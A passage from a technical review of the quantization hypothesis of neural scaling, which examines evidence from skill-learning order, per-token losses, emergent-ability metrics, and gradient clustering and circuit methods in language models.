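The new formulas allow the data exponent to exceed the parameter exponent, as Kaplan and colleagues found, whenever δ_P is greater than α + δ_D. For example, α = 0.105, δ_P = 0.38 and δ_D = 0 reproduce both of their exponents. But the theory is now harder to refute, because its three adjustable constants can fit any two positive exponents less than 1. To test the formulas, someone would have to measure separately how many parameters and how much data each skill needs.

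Minniti and colleagues tested only the case where both costs are zero. They built trees in which each level has twice as many positions as the one above, and each position is needed 2.3 to 2.5 times less often. This ratio sets α. They trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks to measure the parameter exponent. They measured the data exponent by following a single wide network on 4,088 tasks, with fresh samples at every step, so that experiment measures the effect of training time as much as the effect of data.

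| α | Parameter exponent, fitted | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, fitted | Earlier half of the fit | Later half of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents should equal α, and they are within 1.4, 3.5 and 5.7 per cent of it, a much closer match than in the original parity experiment. But the points scatter around the fitted lines, which explain about 89 per cent of the variance. There is also only one run per width, and some networks temporarily forgot tasks late in training, so the researchers had to choose an earlier snapshot.

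The data exponents are off by 10, 27 and 14 per cent, and the last two columns show that even this agreement depends on which part of the curve one fits, because the curve flattens as training goes on. For α = 0.339, the slope over the earlier half is almost four times the slope over the later half, and the prediction lies between them.

### The order in language models

All of these experiments use artificial tasks. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu and colleagues studied the order in which real language models learn tasks. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital or translating a word, and 38 composite tasks that mostly chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then writing it backwards. They tested saved snapshots of ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded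 when each model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on each task.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changing between upper and lower case, word forms, translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks. Amber and Crystal, two models trained on very different mixtures of text and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

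Models would learn skills in a similar order if frequency decided the order and their training corpora had similar skill frequencies, but also if difficulty decided it, because a hard task is hard for every model. The agreement between Amber and Crystal slightly favours difficulty, since their data differed. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often each skill is useful in each corpus, which the study does not report.

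The agreement also depends on how one defines learning a task. When Emmy Liu and colleagues recorded the time at which a model reached half or 80 per cent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs to below 0.1. They argue that this relative measure is misleading because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low best score early without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but a fixed pass mark has the drawback that some tasks are easier to score well on than others, which by itself would produce a similar order in every model.

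In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 cases before both. Some of this apparent support for prerequisites is built into the tests. A model that translates a word wrongly will also get it wrong in capitals, so its accuracy on the composite can hardly exceed its accuracy on the translation. The composite would then usually reach 80 per cent accuracy later even if the model learned each task separately. To show that one skill depends on another, a study would have to remove the simpler skill from the training data, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark did for parities.

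### Forecasting when a skill appears

If a network learns a skill once τ training samples have used it, a skill with use frequency p needs about

D = τ/p

tokens of training text. Suppose a skill helps on one token in 10^8 and τ is 1,000. The forecast is 1,000 × 10^8 = 10^11, or 100 billion tokens. That is a tenth of the trillion tokens over which Emmy Liu and colleagues followed their larger models. A skill that helps on one token in 10^10 would need 10 trillion.

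One could estimate τ from a more common skill, but the forecast then depends on how learning time grows as skills get rarer. Suppose a model learns a skill that helps on one token in 10^5 after 10^8 tokens, which again means τ = 1,000. The table gives the forecast for an equally difficult skill that is a thousand times rarer, under each of the timing rules found so far. In single-epoch training with a fixed batch size, tokens are proportional to steps, so the rules for training time also apply to tokens.

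| Rule for learning time | Forecast in tokens |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/p (basic model) | 100 billion |
| p^(−0.98) (tree of 60 positions) | 88 billion |
| p^(−0.81) (original parity experiment) | 27 billion |
| Proportional to rank (Domino model), α = 0.083 | 59 billion |
| Proportional to rank (Domino model), α = 0.4 | 14 billion |

The forecasts differ by a factor of seven. The gap would be wider if the calibrating skill and the skill being forecast were further apart in frequency, and it would nearly disappear if they were almost equally rare.

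Difficulty matters at least as much. With the priority formula, the forecast becomes D = τ κ/p, where κ is the difficulty relative to the calibrating skill. If the skill is ten times as hard, the forecast rises from 100 billion tokens to a trillion, and if it is ten times easier, the forecast falls to 10 billion. In the experiment with the shared three-bit parity, the harder ingredient took about 15 times as long to learn, even though the network needed it at least as often. That factor would raise the forecast to 1.5 trillion tokens. If the skill depends on another that the model learns only after 500 billion tokens, it will take at least that many, however common it is. And if the training text contains no samples on which the parts are useful separately, the model may never learn the skill.

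Liu and colleagues say that we do not yet know how to break language modelling down into skills, let alone how often each skill is used. Counting surface patterns gives at best a rough estimate of these frequencies. The string "2534 + 7261 =" is easy to find, but a table of accounts or a restaurant bill may also call for addition, and a model may predict other tokens correctly without adding. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a high loss on a token as a sign that it needs a rare skill, because the network learns rare skills late. But they note that a token can also have a high loss because nobody could predict it.

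A forecast would need the threshold τ for many skills in the same training setup, along with its spread. If similar skills required anywhere from 100 to 10,000 examples, the forecast of 100 billion tokens would become a range from 10 billion to a trillion. Researchers could measure τ by planting invented skills, such as an artificial code with a fixed rule, in a training corpus at several known frequencies. If a model needs the same number of examples to learn the rule at every frequency, the basic formula holds; otherwise, the results show how to correct it. Planting harder rules at the same frequency would give an independent measure of κ, and planting rules that build on one another would show the effect of prerequisites. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because a larger network may need fewer examples.

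Emmy Liu and colleagues have predicted learning curves without using frequencies. They took a vector from a model's internal activity as it performed each task, then predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, with an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. When they used only the simple tasks as a basis, the average error rose by 13.5 points. The method needs the learning curves of similar tasks over the same stretch of training, so it can estimate a curve that nobody measured, but it cannot forecast a skill that appears only when training goes further than in any previous run.

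## What the loss on single tokens shows

The quantization model predicts how the loss on each token should change as language models grow. Anyone with trained models of different sizes can measure this change, even without a list of the skills that natural text requires.

### The predicted curves

Suppose that a token is monogenic, meaning that it needs only one quantum, k, and that each quantum takes up C parameters. The loss on this token is b for networks with fewer than C × k parameters, which lack the quantum, and a for networks with at least that many. The loss curve for the token is therefore flat except for one step at C × k parameters.

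A polygenic token needs several quanta. If each lowers the loss by its own fixed amount, the loss on the token is its floor plus the reductions from the needed quanta that the network hasn't yet learned. Suppose a token has a floor of 1 bit and needs quanta 10, 300 and 5,000, which lower its loss by 4, 2 and 1 bits. Its loss starts at 8 bits and falls in steps, to 4 bits when the network learns the 10th quantum, 2 bits at the 300th and 1 bit at the 5,000th. If the token instead needed 50 quanta that each lowered the loss by 0.1 bits, the steps would be too small to distinguish the curve from a smooth one.

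The basic model also predicts how losses are distributed across tokens at a given network size. If each token depends on one quantum, and a and b are the same for all tokens, every token has a loss of either a or b, so a histogram of the losses has two peaks. At α = 0.4, a network with 100 quanta has 87 per cent of tokens in the low-loss peak and 13 per cent in the high-loss peak. At the much smaller exponent of the Pythia models, a network with 1,000 quanta has 46 per cent in the low-loss peak and 54 per cent in the high-loss peak, so both would be easy to see. As the network grew, tokens would move from the high-loss peak to the low-loss peak, but the peaks would stay at the same losses.

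The gap between solved and unsolved tokens remains even if the loss before learning varies. In the variant where a network that hasn't learned a quantum guesses from the token's overall frequency, unsolved tokens have a range of high losses and solved tokens have zero loss. After the network has learned 1,000 quanta at the Pythia exponent, no token would have a loss between zero and about 14 bits.

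### Ten million tokens of The Pile

To test this, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. EleutherAI had trained them on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and the tokens came from the part held back for testing.

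Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and their number rose with model size and during training. This fits the idea that models solve more and more tokens completely as they grow, but tokens with near-zero loss contribute very little to the average. Most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on the size of the model. For example, if 50 of 100 tokens have a loss of 0.05 bits, 30 have 2 bits and 20 have 7 bits, the average is about 2 bits, and the 20 hardest tokens contribute almost 70 per cent of it.

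The distribution does not have two peaks. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and call scaling in real language models "much more complicated" than in their parity task. The result rules out the version with one quantum per token and fixed values of a and b. It also counts against the frequency-guessing variant, under which losses of 5 to 10 bits should not occur.

The lack of separate peaks does not rule out discrete skills, since the peaks might merge for two other reasons. Polygenic tokens, which several skills help predict, can have many intermediate losses, and tokens also differ in how predictable they are. If a story introduces a character and 128 names are equally plausible, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/128, so the loss on the name is 7 bits even if the network has every relevant skill. Tokens like this fill the range between the peaks.

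### Steps, slopes and tokens that get worse

The loss on a single token avoids this problem, because the token and its context stay the same while the model changes. Michaud and colleagues inspected many of these curves and found that on some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it should for a monogenic token. More often it dropped at several sizes, and they conclude that if the hypothesis is true, most tokens are polygenic. They show examples from both extremes but don't report how many tokens are in each group.

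The curves are also coarse. The seven models span a 340-fold range of sizes, so each is on average about 2.6 times larger than the one before. A drop that looks like a single step could therefore be a gradual decline between two model sizes. Curves over a training run can be finer, because researchers can save snapshots of the network as often as they like.

The loss on some tokens goes up during those runs. The basic model excludes this, because in it a quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that use it and doesn't change the loss on any others. The induction heads described earlier made "Potter" harder to predict after "Mrs". In a small model trained on Wikipedia, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that, along a given direction in parameter space, the loss on one group of tokens fell as the loss on another rose. As the model got better at noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it got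 worse at similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, though usually by less.

Some of these increases are unavoidable when a network learns to predict uncertain events. Suppose that a network has not yet learned some pattern and gives a continuation a probability of 50 per cent, when it is right 90 per cent of the time. Once the network learns the correct probability, the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.15 on nine tokens out of ten and rises from 1 bit to 3.3 on the tenth, so the average falls to 0.47 bits. The derivation of the power law still holds, because it uses only the average loss over all the samples that need a quantum. But a single token's curve can step up as well as down, even when it depends on only one quantum.

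### Making polygenicity testable

A theory that allows any number of quanta per token can fit almost any loss curve. If the loss is measured at seven model sizes, it can change at most six times between measurements, so a constant minimum loss plus at most six quanta can reproduce any falling curve exactly. If quanta can also raise the loss, six are enough to reproduce any curve. A smooth decline therefore can't refute the quantization model, and the model's ability to fit one is not evidence for it.

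A single sharp drop in loss is not firm evidence either. Michaud and colleagues trained one model of each size, and they acknowledge that some sharp drops could be noise. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, can have different losses on the same token. Among 10 million tokens, a fluke that occurs once in 100,000 would still produce 100 convincing-looking examples.

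They suggest training several networks at each size to see whether the mean loss falls smoothly. But the mean can fall smoothly whether each network learns a skill all at once or gradually. Suppose learning a skill cuts the loss on a token from 10 bits to zero, and 30 per cent of networks learn it at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 70 per cent at the one after. The mean loss falls evenly from 7 bits to 5 to 3, although every network has a loss of either 0 or 10. The distribution of losses across runs does distinguish the two cases, because the losses form two clusters if the skill is discrete and a single cluster that moves if learning is gradual.

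Polygenicity can also be tested, because tokens that need the same quantum must succeed and fail together. Suppose 20 of 50 networks of the same size have a high loss on a monogenic token because they lack the quantum it needs. Every other monogenic token that needs this quantum should then have a high loss in the same 20 networks. Two unrelated tokens would match like this by chance about once in 47 trillion cases. The loss on a token that needs several quanta should depend on which of them a network has, and each quantum should recur across many tokens. If the number of different patterns grew as fast as the number of tokens examined, the theory would explain nothing.

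Nobody has run this test on a full-sized language model, since it would require training dozens of them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues did something similar with small transformers in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained hundreds of networks of each size, differing only in random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. On a counting task with the same data and settings, accuracy rose almost linearly with size for one seed but jumped suddenly for another.

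Accuracy is all-or-nothing, which might create the clusters by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore also took the highest loss on any single token of each answer and averaged it over the test sums. The clusters remained under this measure, which changes continuously as the network's predictions change.

The most common result jumped at a certain network size, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually, as did their average accuracy. One-layer networks never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were. The two clusters appeared abruptly at three layers, well before most networks succeeded.

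They also found two clusters in a pretrained language model. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used 80 random resets for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the text was MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some scored near zero and others at least 25 per cent, which is what guessing among four options gives. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. At the 10 per cent mixture, the distribution of the smaller model's losses also had two peaks, and a statistical test gave a probability below one in a thousand of this arising from a single-peaked distribution.

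A score near zero means that the model didn't produce a valid answer letter, so the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned a simple skill, the format of the test. Even so, these experiments support QH1, the assumption that a network either has a skill or lacks it, for the tasks they cover. They fit less well with the assumption that a network of a given size always has the same skills, because two networks of equal size, trained on the same data, can differ in a skill by chance alone.

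Chance can make a larger network worse on average. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of network size because the probability of success dropped, although the accuracy of the successful networks kept rising. The basic model does not account for this, since in it extra parameters only add skills.

### Abrupt abilities and the choice of metric

Much of the interest in sudden learning began with test scores, not with losses on tokens. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and the small models' results could not be used to predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such cases come from how researchers score answers.

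Suppose an addition problem has a five-token answer, which is scored as correct only if all five tokens are right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of p, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. Independence doesn't hold in practice, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the approximation reproduces the published pattern. The table shows how the chance of a fully correct answer changes when each larger model has half the per-token loss of the one before.

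| Loss per token, in bits | Probability of each correct token | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.0001% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 42% | 0.8 |
| 0.125 | 0.92 | 65% | 0.4 |

The share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The sharp rise does not reflect a sudden change inside the models. With only 100 test problems, the first two models would probably score exactly zero, and a reader would conclude that they could not add at all.

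Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench abilities that an earlier list had classed as emergent appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice, which are both either 1 or 0.

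However, Schaeffer and colleagues used only four GPT-3 models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest. With so few models so far apart in size, a sudden improvement can look gradual as easily as a gradual one can look sudden. The researchers also say they are not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some previous claims of such abilities appear to be mirages.

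Other researchers had anticipated the objection or replied to it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised the term, checked three BIG-Bench tasks where the model writes out its answer. The jump appeared under every available score, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and one version of ROUGE also fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 5 to 10 per cent.

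*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides a better check. It uses MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, to evaluate models at different points in training. Instead of accuracy, it measures the probability that the model gives to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of all the predicted probabilities. Both measures are continuous, but both still changed abruptly once the average training loss fell below a certain level. The experiment with the reset Qwen models suggests that the answer format could be the reason. Every question requires it, so a model that learns the format may improve on all the questions at once.

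*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the partial-credit score. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to using the score to measure arithmetic ability, but it doesn't show that the ability arrives suddenly.

The argument that sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring only partly affects the quantization model. The loss on a single token is continuous, so a sharp drop in it cannot come from such scoring. But the argument does weaken the case that the theory is needed, because Michaud and colleagues proposed it partly to explain why abilities appear suddenly. If most of those cases come from scoring, a theory without discrete skills could account for them.

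They answer that the model allows both kinds of task. A task improves gradually if the quanta it needs are far apart in the quanta sequence, and abruptly if it needs one quantum or several close together. Schaeffer and colleagues call the quanta idea a very interesting hypothesis that merits more study, and say that some abilities may be truly abrupt while others only look abrupt because of how they are scored. But the quanta explanation has the same weakness as polygenicity, because either shape of curve is compatible with the model unless someone identifies a task's quanta beforehand.

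Even when a sudden drop in the loss is real, the network may have learned parts of the skill earlier. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, studied tasks where the loss barely improves over a large range of computation and then falls abruptly. By examining the networks' internal activity, they found that intermediate results needed for the solution had formed while the loss was still flat. Removing individual ones made performance on the task worse. In such cases the loss drops when the network learns the last of several parts that it learned separately, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a quantum as indivisible.

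### Splitting one token's loss into several curves

The loss on a token might also contain several jumps even when it looks smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues split this loss by direction in parameter space, using a method they call POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). The method assumes that different skills develop through movement in different directions.

They first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they add the direction in which the average loss curves most strongly, excluding those already chosen. This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In their arithmetic experiment, they added one direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. They then dropped those along which the average loss had risen over the whole run, since these mostly reflect the parameters swinging back and forth.

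Next they work out how much of each token's change in loss comes from movement along each direction. If the parameters move a distance m along a direction between two snapshots, the change in the token's loss due to that movement is approximately

s m + ½ c m²,

where s is the slope of the token's loss along the direction and c is its curvature. With a slope of −2 bits per unit of distance, a curvature of 4 and a movement of 0.1, the change is −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18 bits. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives one curve for each token and direction, which they call the projected loss.

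Finally, they group tokens whose projected losses along the same direction have a similar shape over time. They leave out tokens whose projected loss rose, and the grouping algorithm sets aside any that fit no group. Because they group tokens separately for each direction, one token can belong to several groups, as a polygenic token should.

The method was tested on a small addition model, a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters. The known skills were the four digit positions of the answer and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. The measure of how well each method isolates carrying was the highest share of carry tokens in any of its groups. A group counted as having a "hidden breakthrough" if its curves bent most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened out.

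| Method | Highest share of carry tokens in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with the chosen directions in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The first row is no better than chance. With random digits, a carry into the tens occurs in 45 per cent of sums and a carry into the hundreds in just under 50 per cent. So the ordinary loss curves show almost no trace of carrying, but splitting the loss recovers it nearly perfectly. The best group covered about 74 per cent of the carry tokens that were not set aside.

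Part of the improvement comes from having more chances. POLCA produces a separate set of groups for each of up to 50 directions, and the table reports the best of them, while the ordinary loss is grouped only once. Random directions, which also provide many chances, reach 90 per cent. The choice of directions does matter for the late bends, which are rare along random directions.

The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also loose. It depends only on when a curve bends most, and even a perfectly gradual curve has such a point. The 36 per cent figure therefore shows that many groups were still changing after the average loss had flattened, but it does not measure how sudden the changes were. Suddenness has to be judged from the plotted curves, some of which contain sharp drops.

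In the Wikipedia experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked the loss of a three-layer network with 40 million parameters on 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of these had at least one group of tokens that the researchers could describe in simple grammatical terms. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss dropped suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens declined smoothly. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss revealed jumps only very early in training. The search for simple grammatical labels could not have found skills of other kinds.

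Movement along a direction increased the loss on an average of 47 per cent of tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 53 per cent in the Wikipedia one, so they had to leave those tokens out. A direction therefore doesn't behave like a quantum that helps some tokens and doesn't affect the others. Progress on about half of the tokens typically came at the expense of the rest, and movement along other directions had to make up for it.

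This also limits what we can conclude from a jump in the projected loss. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 1 bit while movement along another raises it by 1 bit, the method records two sudden changes, although the model's prediction for that token stayed the same. The number of jumps depends on the choice of directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. They add that one direction could mix several concepts.

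The arithmetic result is the more convincing of the two, because the researchers knew about carrying independently of the method, which identified it. It supports the claims that a token can depend on several skills learned at different times, and that an ordinary loss curve can hide them. But the experiments follow one network through training, so they can't show that a larger network has the same skills as a smaller one plus some new ones. They also don't show that each skill is indivisible or estimate how often the network uses each one, and the power law depends on those frequencies.

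## Looking for the skills inside a language model

Nobody can list the skills behind natural text in advance, so researchers have looked for them inside trained networks, partly to estimate how often a network uses each one. Michaud and colleagues used a method they call quanta discovery from gradients (QDG), which groups tokens by the part of the network that seems to predict them.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

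The gradient of the loss on one token has one entry per parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. If a network uses the same module to predict two tokens, the entries for that module's parameters should be nonzero and similar in both gradients, while those for irrelevant modules should be near zero. If it uses different modules, the two gradients should hardly overlap. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat similar gradients as a sign of a shared mechanism, though they admit this is crude.

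QDG starts by filtering the tokens. The researchers kept only tokens on which the model had a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the true token a probability above 90 per cent. They did this because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and because they expected tokens with very low loss to depend on a single quantum more often. They then dropped tokens that the model could have copied, that is, those that had followed the same two tokens earlier in the document. Such tokens are common, and QDG had trouble grouping them in early trials.

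For each remaining token, they computed the gradient over the parameters in the attention layers and in the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. They left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, because the gradients for those tables may mostly reflect which tokens go in and come out.

The next step scales every gradient to length 1 so that only its direction matters. Without scaling, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. A token predicted with 99.9 per cent confidence has a gradient roughly a hundredth as long as one predicted with 90 per cent, even if both use the same module.

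The dot product of two scaled gradients is the cosine of the angle between them. QDG converts this cosine, C, into an angular similarity between 0 and 1. If it uses the standard formula, the similarity is 1 − arccos(C)/π.

Suppose a network has only three parameters, and the gradients on tokens A, B and C are (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5). All three have length 5, so the scaled gradients are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine between A and B is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees. The cosine between C and either of the others is 0, a right angle. With the standard formula, the similarities are:

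| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.91 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Finally, spectral clustering divides the tokens into groups. It treats the similarity between two tokens as the strength of a link between them. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links give each token a short list of coordinates, so that strongly linked tokens end up close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the tokens around central points. The researcher has to choose the number of groups. In the example, choosing two gives {A, B} and {C}, but choosing three separates A from B, although they use the same parameters.

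Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on 10,000 tokens from The Pile with the smallest Pythia model. This means comparing about 50 million pairs of gradients, which takes a few hours on a powerful graphics processor. Ten times as many tokens would require a hundred times as many comparisons.

### What the clusters contain

With 400 clusters, the average cluster has 25 tokens. In most clusters the model predicts the same token every time, but Michaud and colleagues read them and found that the predictions in a cluster usually had a shared reason. One cluster instead contains continuations of numerical sequences, where the correct next number varies.

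Michaud described another cluster in an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*. Its tokens are line breaks in texts with a limited line length. To predict them, a model has to infer the line length from earlier lines and detect when the current line has reached it. He also said that some of the clusters are "junk". Spectral clustering has to put every token in a cluster, even if it doesn't belong with any others. He suggested that perhaps 200 clusters are usable.

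The researchers repeated the procedure on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, with a looser limit of 1 bit of loss. Many of the 400 clusters contain words that complete stock phrases, such as "time" after "Once upon a". Others are more general. One contains commas after opening phrases such as "A few moments later", and another contains nouns that the story has already mentioned, such as the wagon that a boy gets back.

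The clusters show that gradients carry some information about why a model predicts a token. They are weaker evidence that the model is made of separate skills. Michaud pointed out in the interview that the clustering forces each token into exactly one group, and the same procedure would cut a smooth continuum into 400 pieces. The method also assumes that every token is monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues call likely unrealistic. They judged the clusters by reading them, which makes it easy to find a pattern after the fact.

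A test with known skills avoids this last problem. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tried several ways of recovering the skills in LEGO, an artificial reasoning dataset. Clustering examples by a trained model's internal representation of the last token assigned 38 per cent of them to the right skill. The best method assigned 61 per cent correctly. It followed the examples through ten training runs with different mixtures of skills, checking the model 120 times in each run. Following examples through training also helped Kangaslahti and colleagues to isolate the skill of carrying digits in addition. QDG uses only the finished network, so it cannot use information about when the network learned each skill.

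### What the cluster sizes can support

If each cluster is one quantum, its size shows how often the model uses that quantum, and plotting cluster size against rank on log-log axes should give a straight line with slope −(α + 1). For the Pythia models, α is about 0.08, so the slope should be about −1.08.

The curve depends on the number of clusters, which the theory does not specify. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted the curves for many cluster counts together and measured the slope of their envelope, the outline the curves form. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was −1.24. They estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 and conclude that the result is very roughly compatible with their theory.

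They also tested QDG on data where they knew the answer. They trained a network on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, then applied QDG to 10,000 samples that the network had solved. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the slope of the envelope was about −1.1, while the true slope was −1.4.

In a further test, they simulated the gradients by giving each of 1,000 subtasks a random centre and scattering the gradients of its tokens around it. The curves looked most like those from the language model when the space had 1,000 dimensions and the scatter was large. In that setting, the gradients of two tokens from the same subtask have a cosine of only about 0.2, which is an angle of about 78 degrees. The envelope became steeper as the true exponent rose from 0.8 to 1.5, but estimates of the exponent were off by about 0.2.

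The parity test is the more troubling of the two because the method missed the true slope by 0.3 even with gradients from a real network and an exact division into subtasks. Data with a true slope of −1.4 can produce a measured slope near −1.1, so even a measurement of exactly −1.08 on the language model would not have shown that α is 0.08. If QDG flattened the language model's curve as much as it flattened the parity curve, the true slope would be about −1.5, further from the prediction than the measured value.

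An error of 0.2 is also large compared with α. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about 34 million times as many quanta if α is 0.04 and about 5 times as many if α is 0.44.

The sample is too small to measure how often the rarer quanta are used. If the model had learned 1,000 quanta with the frequencies the theory predicts, about 12 of 10,000 solved tokens would use the 100th quantum and one would use the 1,000th. Chance alone would change the size of many clusters by a third or more. The filter also adds a bias, because it excludes copying and any skill that the model uses mainly on tokens it can't predict with confidence.

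Word frequencies could also explain the unequal cluster sizes more simply. In most clusters, the predicted token is always the same, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law with a slope close to −1. A method that sorted tokens only by the word they predict would therefore find a similar power law. Separating this explanation from the theory would require comparing QDG with such a method on the same tokens.

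The experiment supports the claim that a small language model has many recognisable behaviours and uses some of them far more often than others. The experiment does not measure α, and it cannot distinguish the quantization model from a theory with a different power law.

### From clusters to circuits

A cluster shows what a model can do but not how the model does it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which Michaud co-wrote, used his clustering approach as the first stage of an automatic search for mechanisms. The researchers collected thousands of behaviours from Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the family, and looked for the internal parts responsible for each one.

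Marks and colleagues describe those parts with sparse autoencoders. As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers at every token, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild these activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for something recognisable, such as a plural noun. Their dictionaries have 64 times as many features as the activations have entries. The reconstruction leaves out 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and they keep this remainder in the analysis as an error term.

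To find which features matter for a cluster, they estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's prediction. An exact answer would require rerunning the model for every feature, so they approximate the change by multiplying the feature's strength by the slope of the prediction with respect to that strength. They average these effects over the tokens in the cluster and keep the features with the largest averages. The same procedure finds the important connections between features, and these features and connections together form a circuit.

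They checked the method on subject-verb agreement, where the model must prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance. Explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

One of these circuits is also informative about quanta. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to match the verb to "athlete". A simplified circuit of 86 parts does this by two routes. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features that recognise the end of the inserted clause pass this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. A single prediction therefore depends on several parts. Largely the same circuit handles sentences with a prepositional phrase in the middle, such as the one about the secretaries.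 It overlaps less with the circuit for simple sentences, so the units of the mechanism don't match grammatical categories.

Finding a circuit for a cluster doesn't show that the cluster is a quantum, because the procedure returns the most important features for any set of tokens, even a meaningless one. The evidence would be stronger if the circuit also explained new tokens with the same behaviour, and if removing it left other behaviours intact.

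### Dividing the parameters instead of the tokens

Parameter decomposition allows for several mechanisms working on the same token. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early form, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The aim is to write the network's whole list of parameters as a sum of components, so that each component is one mechanism and each input needs only a few of them.

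For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the input is always either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The output is (2, 0) in the first case and (0, 2) in the second, and both calculations use all four entries of the matrix. But the matrix is the sum of two components, one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The second component gives zero on the input (1, 1), and the first gives zero on (1, −1), so each input needs only one of them.

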